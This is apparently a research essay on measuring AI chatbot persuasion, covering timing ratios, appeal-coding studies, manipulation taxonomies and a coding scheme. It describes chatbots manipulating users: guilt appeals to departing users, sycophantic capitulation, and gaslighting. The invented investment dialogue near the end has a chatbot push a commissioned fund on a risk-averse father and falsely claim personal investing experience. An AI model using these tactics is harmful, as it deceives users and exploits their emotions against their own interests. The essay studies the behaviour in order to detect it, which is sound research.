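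Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* says that the consultants challenged the model 132 times and that it escalated every time. The newsletter comes from a company that sells courses in checking AI output, so it is weak support for such a strong claim. If the count of 132 is right, about 3% of the logged prompts were challenges. The thousands of ordinary prompts could serve as a comparison, but neither Walsh nor Stackpole reports how often the model made the same appeals after them.

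Other researchers have found models doing the opposite. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a test by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disagreed with correct answers about the climate. All 15 models abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tried something similar in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three gave in. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that seven models gave in to misinformed users who kept arguing, a weakness that a single question might not reveal.

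These results don't contradict the consultants' experience, because the models and tasks differed, but they mean that a challenge doesn't always have the same effect on what a model writes. Researchers could record how often a model revises its answer after correct objections and after mistaken ones. A model that revised 80% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second would be responding to the merits of the objections. If it revised 50% of the time in both cases, it would be responding only to the disagreement.

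### A timing ratio

Both cases have the same structure. The user gives a signal, such as a goodbye or an objection, and the question is whether a particular cue becomes more common straight afterwards. A simple ratio measures this:

timing ratio = rate of the cue in replies to the signal / rate of the cue in all other replies

Suppose a companion chatbot writes 1,040 replies, and 40 of them answer a goodbye. It appeals to guilt in 12 of those 40 and in 30 of the other 1,000. The rates are 30% and 3%, so the timing ratio is 10. A researcher who ignored the order of the turns would find guilt appeals in only 42 of the 1,040 replies, or 4%, and might conclude that the chatbot rarely uses guilt.

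A ratio of 1 would mean that the cue is as common elsewhere as it is after the signal. The 37.4% rate from the companion apps would give a ratio of 1 if the chatbots used such cues just as often elsewhere, or about 10 if the rate elsewhere were 3.7%. Researchers should publish both rates along with the ratio, since 0.3% against 0.03% also gives 10 but matters much less. The ratio is informative only for cues that could appear anywhere in a conversation, which excludes "You're leaving already?" because it can hardly occur except at a goodbye.

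To calculate the ratio, researchers need transcripts with the turns in order and a label for the user's state at each turn. A list of phrases will find most goodbyes, but it will also match "my ex never even said goodbye". Hesitation and distress are harder to recognise, and researchers need to check how well coders agree on them, as they do for the appeals. Having different people label the users' messages and the chatbot's replies would help, because a coder who has just marked a goodbye may be quicker to see guilt in the reply.

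The signal also has to occur often enough. With 12 cues in 40 goodbyes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 5.5 to 18, even if every reply is independent of the others. With only four goodbyes, a single guilt appeal would give a ratio of about 8, and a second would double it. At the rate De Freitas and colleagues found for Flourish, roughly 350 conversations would yield 40 that contain a goodbye.

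A high ratio can be misleading if conversations with goodbyes differ from the rest. People say goodbye more often in long conversations. If chatbots also use more guilt in long conversations, the ratio will rise even if the goodbye itself has no effect. Comparing replies within the same conversation reduces this problem.

Researchers can copy a conversation with a language model, end one copy with a goodbye and the other with an ordinary remark, and compare the model's replies. Everything before the last message is then identical, which no experiment with human speakers can achieve. De Freitas and colleagues' audit already used scripted users, so adding a second set of conversations without the goodbye would have been enough to make this comparison.

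Even a carefully measured timing ratio doesn't show that the timing is manipulative, because good advice also depends on timing. A chatbot that gives out a crisis line after users mention suicide, and almost never otherwise, would have a very high ratio and be acting correctly. It might also be right to keep such a user talking a little longer. For a suspicious cue, researchers could ask whether its timing makes it easier or harder for the user to weigh what the chatbot says. For example, a warning about side effects is more useful before someone books an appointment than after. If a chatbot always gives the warning afterwards, it has left it out when it would have been more useful, and counting the cues in its replies wouldn't detect the omission.

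### What a model can know about the moment

A speaker who chooses a moment has to know something about it. A model can always use the current conversation, where the user may say that he is tired or has to leave. If it can also read earlier chats, it may know that his father is ill, or that he tends to agree to things late at night. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* notes that people often write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, so their chat histories reveal private thoughts and feelings. A chatbot could also prompt people to reveal them. An operator may add personal data, such as age or past purchases.

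Experiments on persuasion using personal data have had mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents had information about the participant's background. When GPT-4 had this information and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. But The Decoder reports that three ways of personalising messages had effects of less than one percentage point in the 91,000 political conversations that showed the importance of facts.

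Neither result is much evidence about timing. A user's age and education don't change during a conversation, so they can help a model choose what to say to that user but are little help in choosing when to say it. For timing, the model needs information that does change, such as the user's mood or how close the user is to a decision. Researchers could study this by giving a model the same facts about every user and varying only whether they also tell it that the user has had a bad day.

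Mood is especially difficult because the model usually has to infer it. Short replies at two in the morning may come from someone who is upset, or from a nurse on a night shift. If a chatbot offers comfort and then a subscription whenever it infers sadness, its timing depends on that inference, even when the user isn't sad. Researchers should therefore ask users about their mood separately, and calculate the timing ratio both for the mood users report and for the mood their messages suggest. If the ratio is high only for the mood suggested by the messages, the model is reacting to wording that looks sad, and some of the users it targets will not be sad.

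An AI's speed can be mistaken for good timing. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with expert persuaders, they gave the experts a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI was still more persuasive. The coached experts tied only with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could supply quickly, and less from knowing when to make a point.

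### Timing that nobody chose

Developers may not have intended companions to plead with users who are leaving. Training data drawn from human conversation and fiction includes many scenes in which someone begs a lover to stay. On Character.ai, users write the characters, and some may make them possessive on purpose. If a developer rewards replies that keep people talking, training could also produce pleas at the goodbye.

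Whether a timing ratio measures kairos depends on how kairos is defined. It can mean the fit between a remark and its moment, which can happen by accident, as when a friend phones just as bad news arrives. The Greek teachers of oratory treated it as a skill, which requires someone to recognise an opportunity and use it. The ratio measures only a pattern in the replies, so it can't show whether anyone or anything recognised an opportunity.

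De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies design these replies, since their revenue depends on engagement and the one app built around wellness produced none. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. Replies hinting that the user would miss something kept people longest and did not make readers more inclined to quit the app, yet they made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. A company that had designed its replies to keep customers would presumably have used them far more. The most common reply, that the user was leaving too soon, is also something a person might say without any plan. The pattern could still come from a company rewarding engagement crudely, or from it not looking at the replies.

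Hila Lifshitz, who worked on the consultants study, makes a similar claim about GPT-4, telling Walsh that its logic is "designed for adoption and stickiness". The study recorded what the model wrote to consultants, but those replies alone can't establish what the developer intended. Better evidence would come from the operator's instructions to the model, the goals used in training, and timing ratios measured before and after a developer trains a model for engagement.

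The answer matters for blame and for any definition of manipulation that requires an intention. It matters less on Klenk's account. A company that knows its chatbot pleads with departing users, and keeps the behaviour because they stay, is indifferent to whether they have a reason to stay, even if the first plea was unintended.

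## Whether the appeals predict changed minds

De Freitas and colleagues assigned replies at random, so they could conclude that certain replies kept people chatting. Researchers who study logos, ethos and pathos have more often collected messages, scored the appeals in each one, and checked whether higher scores correlated with more changed minds.

Three studies from 2026 take this approach. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Jared Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with American adults and asked the adults for their opinion after every message. In *Persuasion Index*, Liancheng Gong and colleagues tested a set of word counts on four public collections of arguments. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Lin Chen, Yitong Chen and Yong Li used replies from Change My View, where the original poster can mark a reply that changed their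 view.

### Three ways to score an appeal

Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score each of GPT-5's messages on each appeal as 0 (absent), 1 (somewhat present) or 2 (dominant). Ethos counted only when the speaker built up their own credibility, so quoting an expert was usually not enough. The researchers report no check of these scores against human coders, even in the appendix. That check matters because it is harder to agree on how strong an appeal is than on whether it is present.

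Lin Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5.1, but asked it only whether each appeal was present. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies themselves, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.66 across the three appeals. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.57 with one and 0.74 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Gong and colleagues scored text with word lists and fixed rules. Their index has 55 narrow features, grouped into 15 dimensions:

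| Appeal | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Logos | Evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, opponent's view |
| Ethos | Authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, style |
| Pathos | Sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, propaganda |

Some features record only whether a cue is present. For many of the others, the score depends on *r*, the number of matches per 100 words:

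score = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*)

A 200-word message with four urgent phrases has an *r* of 2 and scores 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With eight such phrases it would score 0.86, and with sixteen 0.98, so each additional phrase adds less. But a 20-word reply with a single match has an *r* of 5 and scores 0.92, so the formula suits essays better than short chat messages. The score for a dimension is the average of its features' scores.

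Some cues count towards more than one score. The phrase "according to" raises the scores for evidence, authority and propaganda, which belong to three different appeals. The word "hour" counts towards both specificity and urgency, even in a sentence about opening times.

To test the index, an annotator who could not see the scores compared pairs of texts, one that scored high on a dimension and one that scored low. The annotator chose the higher-scoring text in 249 of 289 pairs, or 86.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was perfect for politeness, sentiment and style, but only 65% for specificity. The researchers took the pairs from opposite ends of the scale, which made the task fairly easy compared with judging two texts with middling scores.

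### Ethos and smaller changes in belief

Participants in the GPT-5 experiment rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argued for the other side. They rated the claim again after each of its four messages and once more at the end. For the main analysis of appeals, Moore and colleagues used 32 of these conversations and a regression equation:

belief change = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × logos + *b*₂ × pathos + *b*₃ × ethos + *b*₄ × starting belief + error

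Belief change is positive if the participant moved towards GPT-5's side. Each appeal score is an average over all of GPT-5's messages in a conversation, in standard deviations. *b*₃ is therefore the expected difference in belief change between two conversations with the same logos, pathos and starting belief, if one is a standard deviation higher in ethos.

That coefficient was −0.097. If belief runs from 0 to 1, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the participant's belief would move about 10 percentage points less in the conversation with more ethos. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to just below zero. The coefficient for pathos was almost exactly zero.

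The coefficient for logos was −0.091, nearly the same as for ethos, but its p-value was 0.112. These results don't show that ethos puts people off and logos doesn't. Also, if none of the appeals were associated with belief change, three independent tests would still have a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

The researchers then analyzed 750 older debates from the experiment that compared GPT-4 with human opponents. The coefficient for ethos was again negative, at −0.161 (p = 0.031), and neither logos nor pathos was significant. This coefficient isn't comparable with the first because it comes from a model of the odds of ending at a higher level of agreement. An increase of one standard deviation in ethos was associated with about 15% lower odds. The older debates are better evidence because there are many more of them and the model accounts for differences between topics.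 Two negative results also make chance a less likely explanation, but an unreliable judge or a persuader who uses ethos when losing could produce both.

Ethos also depends on who people think is speaking. A story about working in a hospital could make the speaker more credible to people who think it is human, but less credible to people who know it is a chatbot. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what participants were told. The on-screen instructions mentioned a conversation with "another participant". The appendix says the researchers told people beforehand that they would talk to an AI, while the methods and ethics material also describes telling them afterwards.

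The result also doesn't apply to every kind of ethos. Moore and colleagues cite a finding by Manzoor and colleagues that a debater's reputation can affect the outcome of an online discussion. A score for the wording of a message would miss that effect. In one of the collections Gong and colleagues studied, authority and credibility had a positive coefficient that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their measure includes quoted institutions and experts, which the GPT-5 study mostly excluded.

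### Pathos and larger changes

Pathos did matter in a second set of 84 conversations, all about the claim that social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants by how their ratings changed from message to message. It put 44 in a group whose ratings hardly changed. The ratings of the other 40 changed a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

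One standard deviation more pathos was associated with roughly double the odds of a conversation belonging to the second group (p = 0.043), while logos and ethos were not significant. So ethos mattered in one sample and pathos in the other. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the outcome was the size of the change in the first sample and group membership in the second. But neither result has much support from the other sample.

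Starting belief predicted changes of mind better than pathos did. Most of these participants agreed with the claim at the start, and someone who starts at 90 can drop much further than someone who starts at 55.

We could learn more about appeals from this experiment than these analyses show. The researchers knew what each participant believed after every message, but averaged the appeal scores over the whole conversation. They could instead have tested whether a participant's rating moved more after an emotional message than after the other messages in the same conversation. This would at least remove differences in how easily people are persuaded.

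### How few replies make only one appeal

Lin Chen and colleagues started with 2,262 posts on Change My View that had at least one successful direct reply. They paired each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, so differences between posts can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. This gave 3,016 pairs.

About 97% of the replies contained logos, alone or with other appeals. Only about 160 replies lacked it, so we can learn very little from the data about how people respond when nobody gives them a reason. The same imbalance makes kappa low for a very common label.

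The other two appeals were common in combination but very rare alone. The counts and intervals below follow from the reported percentages:

| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | Approximate number | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos alone | 1.0% | 60 | 42% | 30% to 54% |
| Ethos alone | 0.2% | 13 | 31% | 13% to 58% |
| All three | 15.2% | 917 | 57% | 54% to 60% |

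The researchers paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one, so 50% is the natural comparison. Both intervals for a single appeal include 50%. Ethos alone succeeded in four of 13 replies, and one more success would have raised its rate to 38%. We can't tell from these figures whether ethos or pathos works without an argument.

The rate for replies with all three appeals is much more precise. The researchers also found that replies that added ethos to other appeals succeeded more often, and they suggest that ethos works as an "amplifier" rather than by itself. A lot of data supports the idea that ethos amplifies other appeals, but that data can't separate the effect of an appeal from the effect of everything else in a longer reply.

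### What the word counts predict

Gong and colleagues used the 55 features to predict which arguments succeeded in each of their four collections, with a different definition of success for each. The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Collection | What counts as success | F1 | Accuracy | Always the commoner answer |
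|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of web debate arguments | Crowd workers found it more convincing | 0.77 | 78% | 52% |
| Pairs of debating arguments | Raters judged it better | 0.59 | 59% | 51% |
| Change My View replies | The poster said it changed their view | 0.59 | 59% | 52% |
| Anthropic's persuasion data | A reader's agreement rose by more than one point | 0.43 | 53% | 67% |

The index was best at predicting which argument strangers would call convincing and worst on Anthropic's data, the only collection with attitudes measured before and after reading. Of the arguments it marked as persuasive there, 36% had succeeded, compared with 33% of all the arguments. Comparing its accuracy with the 67% from calling every argument unpersuasive is a little unfair, because the researchers gave the rarer outcome extra weight, which tends to lower accuracy. Even so, calling every argument persuasive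 would have given an F1 of about 0.49, higher than the index's.

Much of the index's success on web debates came from argument length. Removing length alone hurt its performance more than removing any entire dimension except style, which includes length. Style belongs to ethos in this scheme, so someone could report that ethos predicts convincing arguments when the main finding is that longer arguments win.

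Dimensions of the same appeal also had coefficients with opposite signs. In the web debates, evidence had a coefficient of 0.49 and specificity −0.31, though both count as logos. Within pathos, the coefficient was positive for talk of future gains and losses but negative for engagement, which includes personal pronouns and direct questions. These opposing associations would partly cancel out if each appeal were given a single score.

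The coefficients also varied by topic. Evidence was especially important in debates about banning plastic bottles, politeness in debates about abortion, and emotional language in debates about school uniforms. Talking about consequences helped in the debate over whether a lousy father is better than none, but hurt in the debate over who should count as the founder of Singapore.

People plausibly want different things from an argument about bottles and an argument about abortion. But some of the variation between topics is probably noise, because each topic has only 56 to 70 different arguments and the researchers estimated coefficients for 15 dimensions. A new set of arguments on the same topics would show which patterns recur.

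### Language models as a test audience

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers might prefer to ask a language model which message would change someone's mind. Lin Chen and colleagues tested this approach by having eight models each play the original poster and decide whether a reply had changed the poster's view.

The models were correct about 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their agreement with the real posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The best model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the word counts had on replies from the same forum, though the two studies used different selections of replies.

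The models also accepted replies at very different rates, about a third for GLM-4.7 and about 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When asked instead to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, Gemini predicted that the poster would accept only about 20% of the same replies. Gemini's estimate of how persuasive a message is can therefore depend heavily on the instructions.

According to the researchers, the models gave too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. Replies with pathos alone changed the minds of 42% of posters, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. Replies with all three appeals changed the minds of 57% of posters, and the models accepted 66% on average. The pathos figures come from just those 60 replies. Many more replies used all three appeals, but they differ from the rest in other ways too. The models also accepted replies with ethos alone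 slightly less often than people did, which counts against the claim that they overweight credibility. The evidence about which appeals the models misjudge is therefore much weaker than the strong evidence that they are poor substitutes for people.

Moore and colleagues also had language models play the participants in their experiment, but a repeated assertion could sway these simulated participants more than real arguments did. As a check, they replaced GPT-5's arguments with one sentence, repeated every turn, asserting that the claim was true or false. In one conversation about internet censorship, this moved the simulated participant by 89 points, while GPT-5's real arguments had moved it by less than one. Among six persuaders tested on two simple simulators, the repeated sentence ranked first on one and second on the other, ahead of several leading models of early 2026.

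It came last against a third simulator, which stores a set of related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. This simulator seems more realistic, and another model rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones. But the researchers built a sensitivity to logos, ethos or pathos into each simulated person, so the simulator can't be used to discover which appeals work on people.

### How a helpful appeal can look harmful

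Even with perfect labels and a large sample of real people, it would be difficult to tell whether an appeal changed a listener's mind, because the persuader's choice of what to say may depend on the same factors that determine whether the listener is persuaded.

Suppose a chatbot talks to 100 open-minded people and 100 resistant ones. Without ethos, the open-minded people move 20 points and the resistant people move 5. Ethos moves everyone 2 points more. Resistant people ask why they should trust the chatbot, so it uses ethos with 80 of them and with only 20 of the open-minded people.

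| | Open-minded people | Resistant people | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ethos | 20 people, 22 points each | 80 people, 7 points each | 10 points |
| Conversations without ethos | 80 people, 20 points each | 20 people, 5 points each | 17 points |

Ethos could help in every conversation and still be associated with less persuasion overall, if the model uses it more with people who are harder to persuade. This could explain the negative results for ethos, and why appeals to fear were associated with failure to persuade in Google DeepMind's policy experiments. Moore and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to answer people's concerns and win their trust, which would encourage this pattern. Their regression controls for participants' initial beliefs, but two people who both start at 70 can differ greatly in how willing they are to change their minds.

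Length can mislead in the other direction. In the Change My View data, the length of a reply was the strongest positive predictor of success among the features tested. Longer replies also have more room for every appeal. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing ethos, a five-sentence reply has a 23% chance of containing it at least once, and a twenty-sentence reply has a 64% chance. Ethos would then correlate with success even if readers ignored it. This could produce the "amplifier" effect.

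A third possible explanation is the topic of the debate. People may talk about their own experience more when they argue about abortion than about plastic bottles, and few people change their minds about abortion. But the analysis of the 750 older debates controlled for topic and still found a negative association, so topic alone is unlikely to explain it.

Researchers should control for length, topic and signs of resistance in the regression, but they can never be sure they have accounted for every confounder.

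### Changing one appeal and keeping the claims

An experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning the appeal each person sees. Ideally, the messages would make the same claims and differ in only one appeal.

It is difficult to vary one appeal without changing anything else in the message. Deleting the sentence about the father from the flu message would remove a reason as well as an emotion, and make the message shorter. Researchers could instead replace it with "Flu can put older people in hospital", followed by a few neutral words to match the length. To vary ethos, they could swap "I gain nothing whatever you decide" for a neutral sentence about when the trial took place. Logos is the hardest to vary because it consists mostly of the message's claims. Researchers could keep the trial figure and remove only the conclusion that the vaccine probably lowers the reader's risk.

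Gong and colleagues suggest using their index to check that only the intended dimension has changed. The index would detect an accidental difference in length or in the number of figures, but not irony. A rewrite that added "according to" would appear to change all three appeals. Researchers should also ask some readers how they felt and how much they trusted the writer.

Some existing experiments come close to isolating a single appeal. Chen and Eger varied only the emotion in an argument, but their readers did not report their own beliefs before and after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues varied only a message's stated author. Both experiments are better evidence about what an appeal does than any coefficient from the 2026 studies. The election experiments banned facts and reasoning, which changed too much of the conversation at once to show the effect of any one appeal.

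Such an experiment needs many people, because the effect of one sentence is likely to be small. Suppose changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points and the appeal adds 2 points. The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, or about 390 if the appeal added 4 points. They would also need many different messages, since the same appeal may make one message more persuasive and another less.

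### Ratings, actions and lasting beliefs

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that most experiments treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude, measured by before-and-after surveys. They want researchers to study behaviour, lasting changes in belief and how people look for information afterwards.

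There is good evidence that the result depends on what is measured and when. In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed attitudes most were not always the ones that got signatures, and most of the American election chatbots' effect faded within a month. In the GPT-5 conversations, the people who moved most had begun to drift back before the conversation ended, so measuring even a few minutes earlier or later can change the result. Asking for a rating after every message may also affect the answers. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it could encourage people to settle on a number.

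Wardle and colleagues also argue that researchers can't control a chatbot in an experiment the way they control a leaflet. They studied transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello and colleagues had instructed to talk people out of conspiracy theories. From one short prompt, it wrote 1.4 million words, adapting to each participant. It often used counselling techniques that nobody had told it to use, asking open questions and summarising what people had told it.

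This is a good reason not to credit a particular appeal with the effect of a whole conversation. It is less of a problem for random assignment, which still shows what difference the prompt made, and Wardle and colleagues grant that randomized trials can establish causes. Fixed messages give researchers more control but lose the back-and-forth that may make chatbots persuasive, so it would be sensible to test an appeal in both fixed messages and conversations.

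Appeal labels would also miss failures caused by the user's opinion of the chatbot. In the transcripts, some participants rejected the chatbot's case because they thought it was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others thought that liberals had programmed all chatbots. A coder could correctly label every sentence the chatbot wrote and still blame the argument for these failures. Measuring trust beforehand would show whether the same appeal works differently on people who start out suspicious.

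Experiments can measure better outcomes. Researchers could randomly assign people to versions of the flu message, ask for a rating immediately and again a month later, and check with the clinic who had been vaccinated. The version that raised ratings most might not be the one that led the most people to get vaccinated.

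## Combining appeal labels with tests for manipulation

The clinic's records would show which version of the flu message worked, but not whether that version was manipulative. Researchers who want to know both could code each message for its appeals and for signs of manipulation. Whether this is worth the effort depends partly on how much the two sets of labels overlap.

### Where the eight cues fit

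*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines Google DeepMind's eight cues and reports its nine experiments. The cues come from a longer taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Neither paper sorts the cues by appeal, but the definitions suggest which appeal each might belong to.

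| Cue | Closest appeal | Also fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Pathos | – | An exaggerated or invented danger frightens the listener |
| Guilt | Pathos | – | The listener feels that acting, or failing to act, is wrong |
| False urgency or scarcity | Kairos | Pathos | It concerns when to act, and often makes delay frightening |
| Othering and maligning | Ethos | Pathos, logos | It attacks a group's character, stirs anger, and offers someone to blame as an explanation |
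| False promises | Logos | Pathos, ethos | A reward is a reason to act, but it also raises hope and depends on trust |
| Social conformity pressure | Pathos | Logos, ethos | It threatens disapproval, but other people's views can also be evidence or carry authority |
| Doubt about the listener's environment | Ethos | Logos, pathos | It makes other sources less credible, by giving reasons or causing alarm |
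| Doubt about the listener's own perception | None | – | It attacks the listener's trust in themselves |

An appeal to fear also makes a claim about a danger, so a strict coder could add logos. Pathos is still the better label, because the definition requires "excessive negative emotions". False urgency is harder to label. "Only two left" mentions no deadline but concerns an opportunity that may pass, so kairos fits it better than pathos if the listener stays calm.

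Making listeners doubt their own perception includes gaslighting, or trying to destabilise someone's sense of reality. A chatbot might falsely insist, "You asked me for the riskier fund yesterday. You must have forgotten." Coders should give this cue its own label, because Aristotle's three proofs correspond to the speaker, the subject and the listener's emotions, and none covers the listener's confidence in their own judgement. A coder could label the cue ethos, since a user who stops trusting their own memory may rely more on the chatbot, but ethos is about the speaker's credibility, and the harm here is to the listener's ability to judge anything the speaker says.

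Published schemes also classify flattery differently. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts it under pathos, while El-Sayed and colleagues group it with ways of building trust, which is closer to ethos.

The table also shows a gap in the cue list. False promises are the only cue that mainly concerns reasons, and no cue mainly concerns the speaker's own credibility. El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy has 37 entries, including flattery, fake expertise and cherry-picking, but the eight cues include none of these three. Counting these cues would miss a chatbot that misleads by choosing its facts selectively, which matters because models seem to persuade people mainly with facts.

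### Technique lists, Cialdini and Walton

Computer scientists have built longer lists of techniques for SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in automated text analysis. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes 536 news articles in which professional annotators marked 14 propaganda techniques, such as loaded language, slogans and appeals to fear. The 2023 competition used 23 techniques, which *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) lists and groups by their role in an argument. Appeals to fear, popularity and authority count as "justification", while slogans and claims that the time has come to act fall under "call".

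These lists can pinpoint suspect phrases, but researchers disagree about how many techniques there are. Da San Martino and colleagues mention inventories of 7, 24 and 67 techniques. A later version of the 2023 list, *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy*, adds false equivalence and appeals to pity.

Coders also find it hard to agree on which technique a passage uses. *When Agents Persuade* reports that initial agreement on the articles behind the 2020 competition was only 0.24 to 0.28, measured by gamma, which takes account of where each marked passage begins and ends as well as its label. Da San Martino and colleagues report an average of 0.6, but that figure compares each annotator with the final labels, which the annotators had helped to settle. For the 2023 list, Piskorski and colleagues report an alpha of 0.34 before discussion. By contrast, the coders in *When Agents Persuade* reached kappas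 of 0.81 and 0.85 when they only had to decide whether a whole article was propaganda.

Software has done only moderately well on the same tasks. The best system in 2020 had an F1 of 0.52 for finding the passages and 0.62 for naming the technique in a passage annotators had already marked. The organisers later found a bug in the scoring but say the corrected ranking differs little. *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) reports that the leading 2023 system had F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.55 in the languages it was trained on and 0.26 to 0.45 in others. Today's models may well do better.

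A more serious problem for detecting manipulation is that Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that coders could judge from the article itself. They left out card stacking, the selective presentation of evidence, because coders would have had to compare several sources.

The American psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed six principles to explain why people comply with requests: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. He later added unity, a sense of shared identity. An honest speaker can use any of these principles. None of them covers ordinary evidence, so a coder who used only Cialdini's list could not label the trial figure in the flu message.

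Coders can agree well on some of these principles. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), two people checked 75 items for social proof and disagreed on only one, with a kappa of 0.85. Those figures would result if one coder had found three cases and the other four, so they depend on very few examples. Language models generally agreed with each other less than the human coders did, especially on categories that required more judgement.

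Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, catalogued common patterns of argument and attached critical questions to each. If a chatbot cites a doctor, coders would ask whether the doctor is an expert in the right field, really said it, is trustworthy, agrees with other experts and has evidence. These questions come closest to a test for manipulation, because coders have to look beyond the text to answer them. Walton also treated appeals to fear as arguments that can be good or bad. But his questions apply only to arguments, and a chatbot's compliment or plea to stay may not contain one.

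Coders who use Walton's catalogue must also choose among dozens of patterns, and long lists tend to reduce agreement. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), three language models labelled 10,600 messages from conversations about donating to charity. Their kappas were 0.38 to 0.54 when they chose among 41 strategies, and 0.66 to 0.75 when they only separated persuasion from managing the conversation.

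### Should researchers drop the appeals?

There is a good case for dropping the appeal labels. Five of the eight cues fit more than one appeal, and human coders agree poorly on pathos even though the list of appeals is short. Technique names are also more specific. A coder looking for "false urgency" knows to check a deadline, whereas "kairos" could refer to a deadline, a well-timed warning or a plea at a goodbye. Most importantly, identifying the appeal doesn't settle whether a passage is manipulative. A coder with the relevant facts and a good set of critical questions could judge that without labelling the appeal first.

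The best reason to keep the appeals is that they cover honest persuasion as well as suspect wording. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid fear and guilt, and the model starts using misleading statistics instead. The count of cues would fall, and the model would seem to have improved. A researcher who checked every passage of logos, ethos, pathos and kairos would be more likely to notice the change, and could also report what share of each appeal was suspect.

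Coders can also use the appeals to decide which facts to look for. For logos, they check what the evidence leaves out, and for ethos, who gains from the advice. For pathos, they check the belief behind the emotion, and for kairos, the deadline and what the user had just written. But Walton's questions also guide this search, and in more detail. Researchers would have to test whether the appeals help coders in practice.

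### A two-step scheme

The following scheme is an illustration, not an established instrument. It separates the appeal from the judgement about manipulation. *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction when it describes manipulation as the unethical use of rhetorical strategies.

In step one, coders read the conversation in order and label each of the chatbot's sentences with every appeal it makes. They use a separate label for attacks on the listener's own perception. In step two, they receive a sheet of background facts and answer four questions about each labelled sentence with "yes", "no" or "can't tell":

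1. Is the content accurate?
2. Does it bear on the decision?
3. Are the source and the aim open?
4. Would it still persuade a listener who saw how it worked?

Coders mark a sentence as suspect if they answer "no" to any of the questions. They judge each sentence separately because the same speaker can mix honest and manipulative persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on the benefits of exercise but also shames a client about their body.

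The questions draw on different accounts of manipulation. Accuracy matters most if manipulation is trickery, and openness matters most if it is hidden influence. The question about relevance would identify cases where a chatbot appeals to a user's justified anger at a receptionist to discourage the user from getting a vaccine. The last question would identify true evidence that persuades only because the listener doesn't know how the speaker selected it.

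For the last question, coders should judge whether seeing how a sentence works would remove the listener's reason to accept it. They shouldn't try to predict the listener's behaviour, because someone can recognise a guilt trip and still give in. This question still requires the most guesswork, and coders will probably agree on it least.

A sentence that fails only on accuracy may be an honest mistake, so researchers should report such cases separately. They also can't use the scheme to apply Klenk's counterfactual test, which requires more evidence than a transcript.

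### An invented conversation about an investment

This example uses two of the imaginary funds from Google DeepMind's finance experiments. In a good year, £1,000 in the Global Market Fund might gain about £80, and in a bad year it might lose about £20. The same amount in the Future Innovation Fund might gain or lose £250 or more. The other details are new. The chatbot's operator earns a commission on the Future Innovation Fund and has told the chatbot to promote it. The fund gained in each of the past three years but lost 60% the year before that.

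The conversation has six turns. In the first, a man says he has £1,000 for his daughter's driving lessons, which she will start in two years, and asks which fund to choose. The chatbot replies, "In a bad year, the Future Innovation Fund could lose £250 or more, and the Global Market Fund about £20." It adds, "The company that runs me earns a commission on the Future Innovation Fund, so do check these figures yourself."

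In the third turn, the man writes that he lost £400 on a share tip last year and barely slept, so he prefers the safer fund. The chatbot answers, "You barely slept after losing £400, and a bad year in the Future Innovation Fund could feel much the same." It then adds, "Still, that fund has gained in each of the past three years. I've invested through two crashes myself, and I came out ahead."

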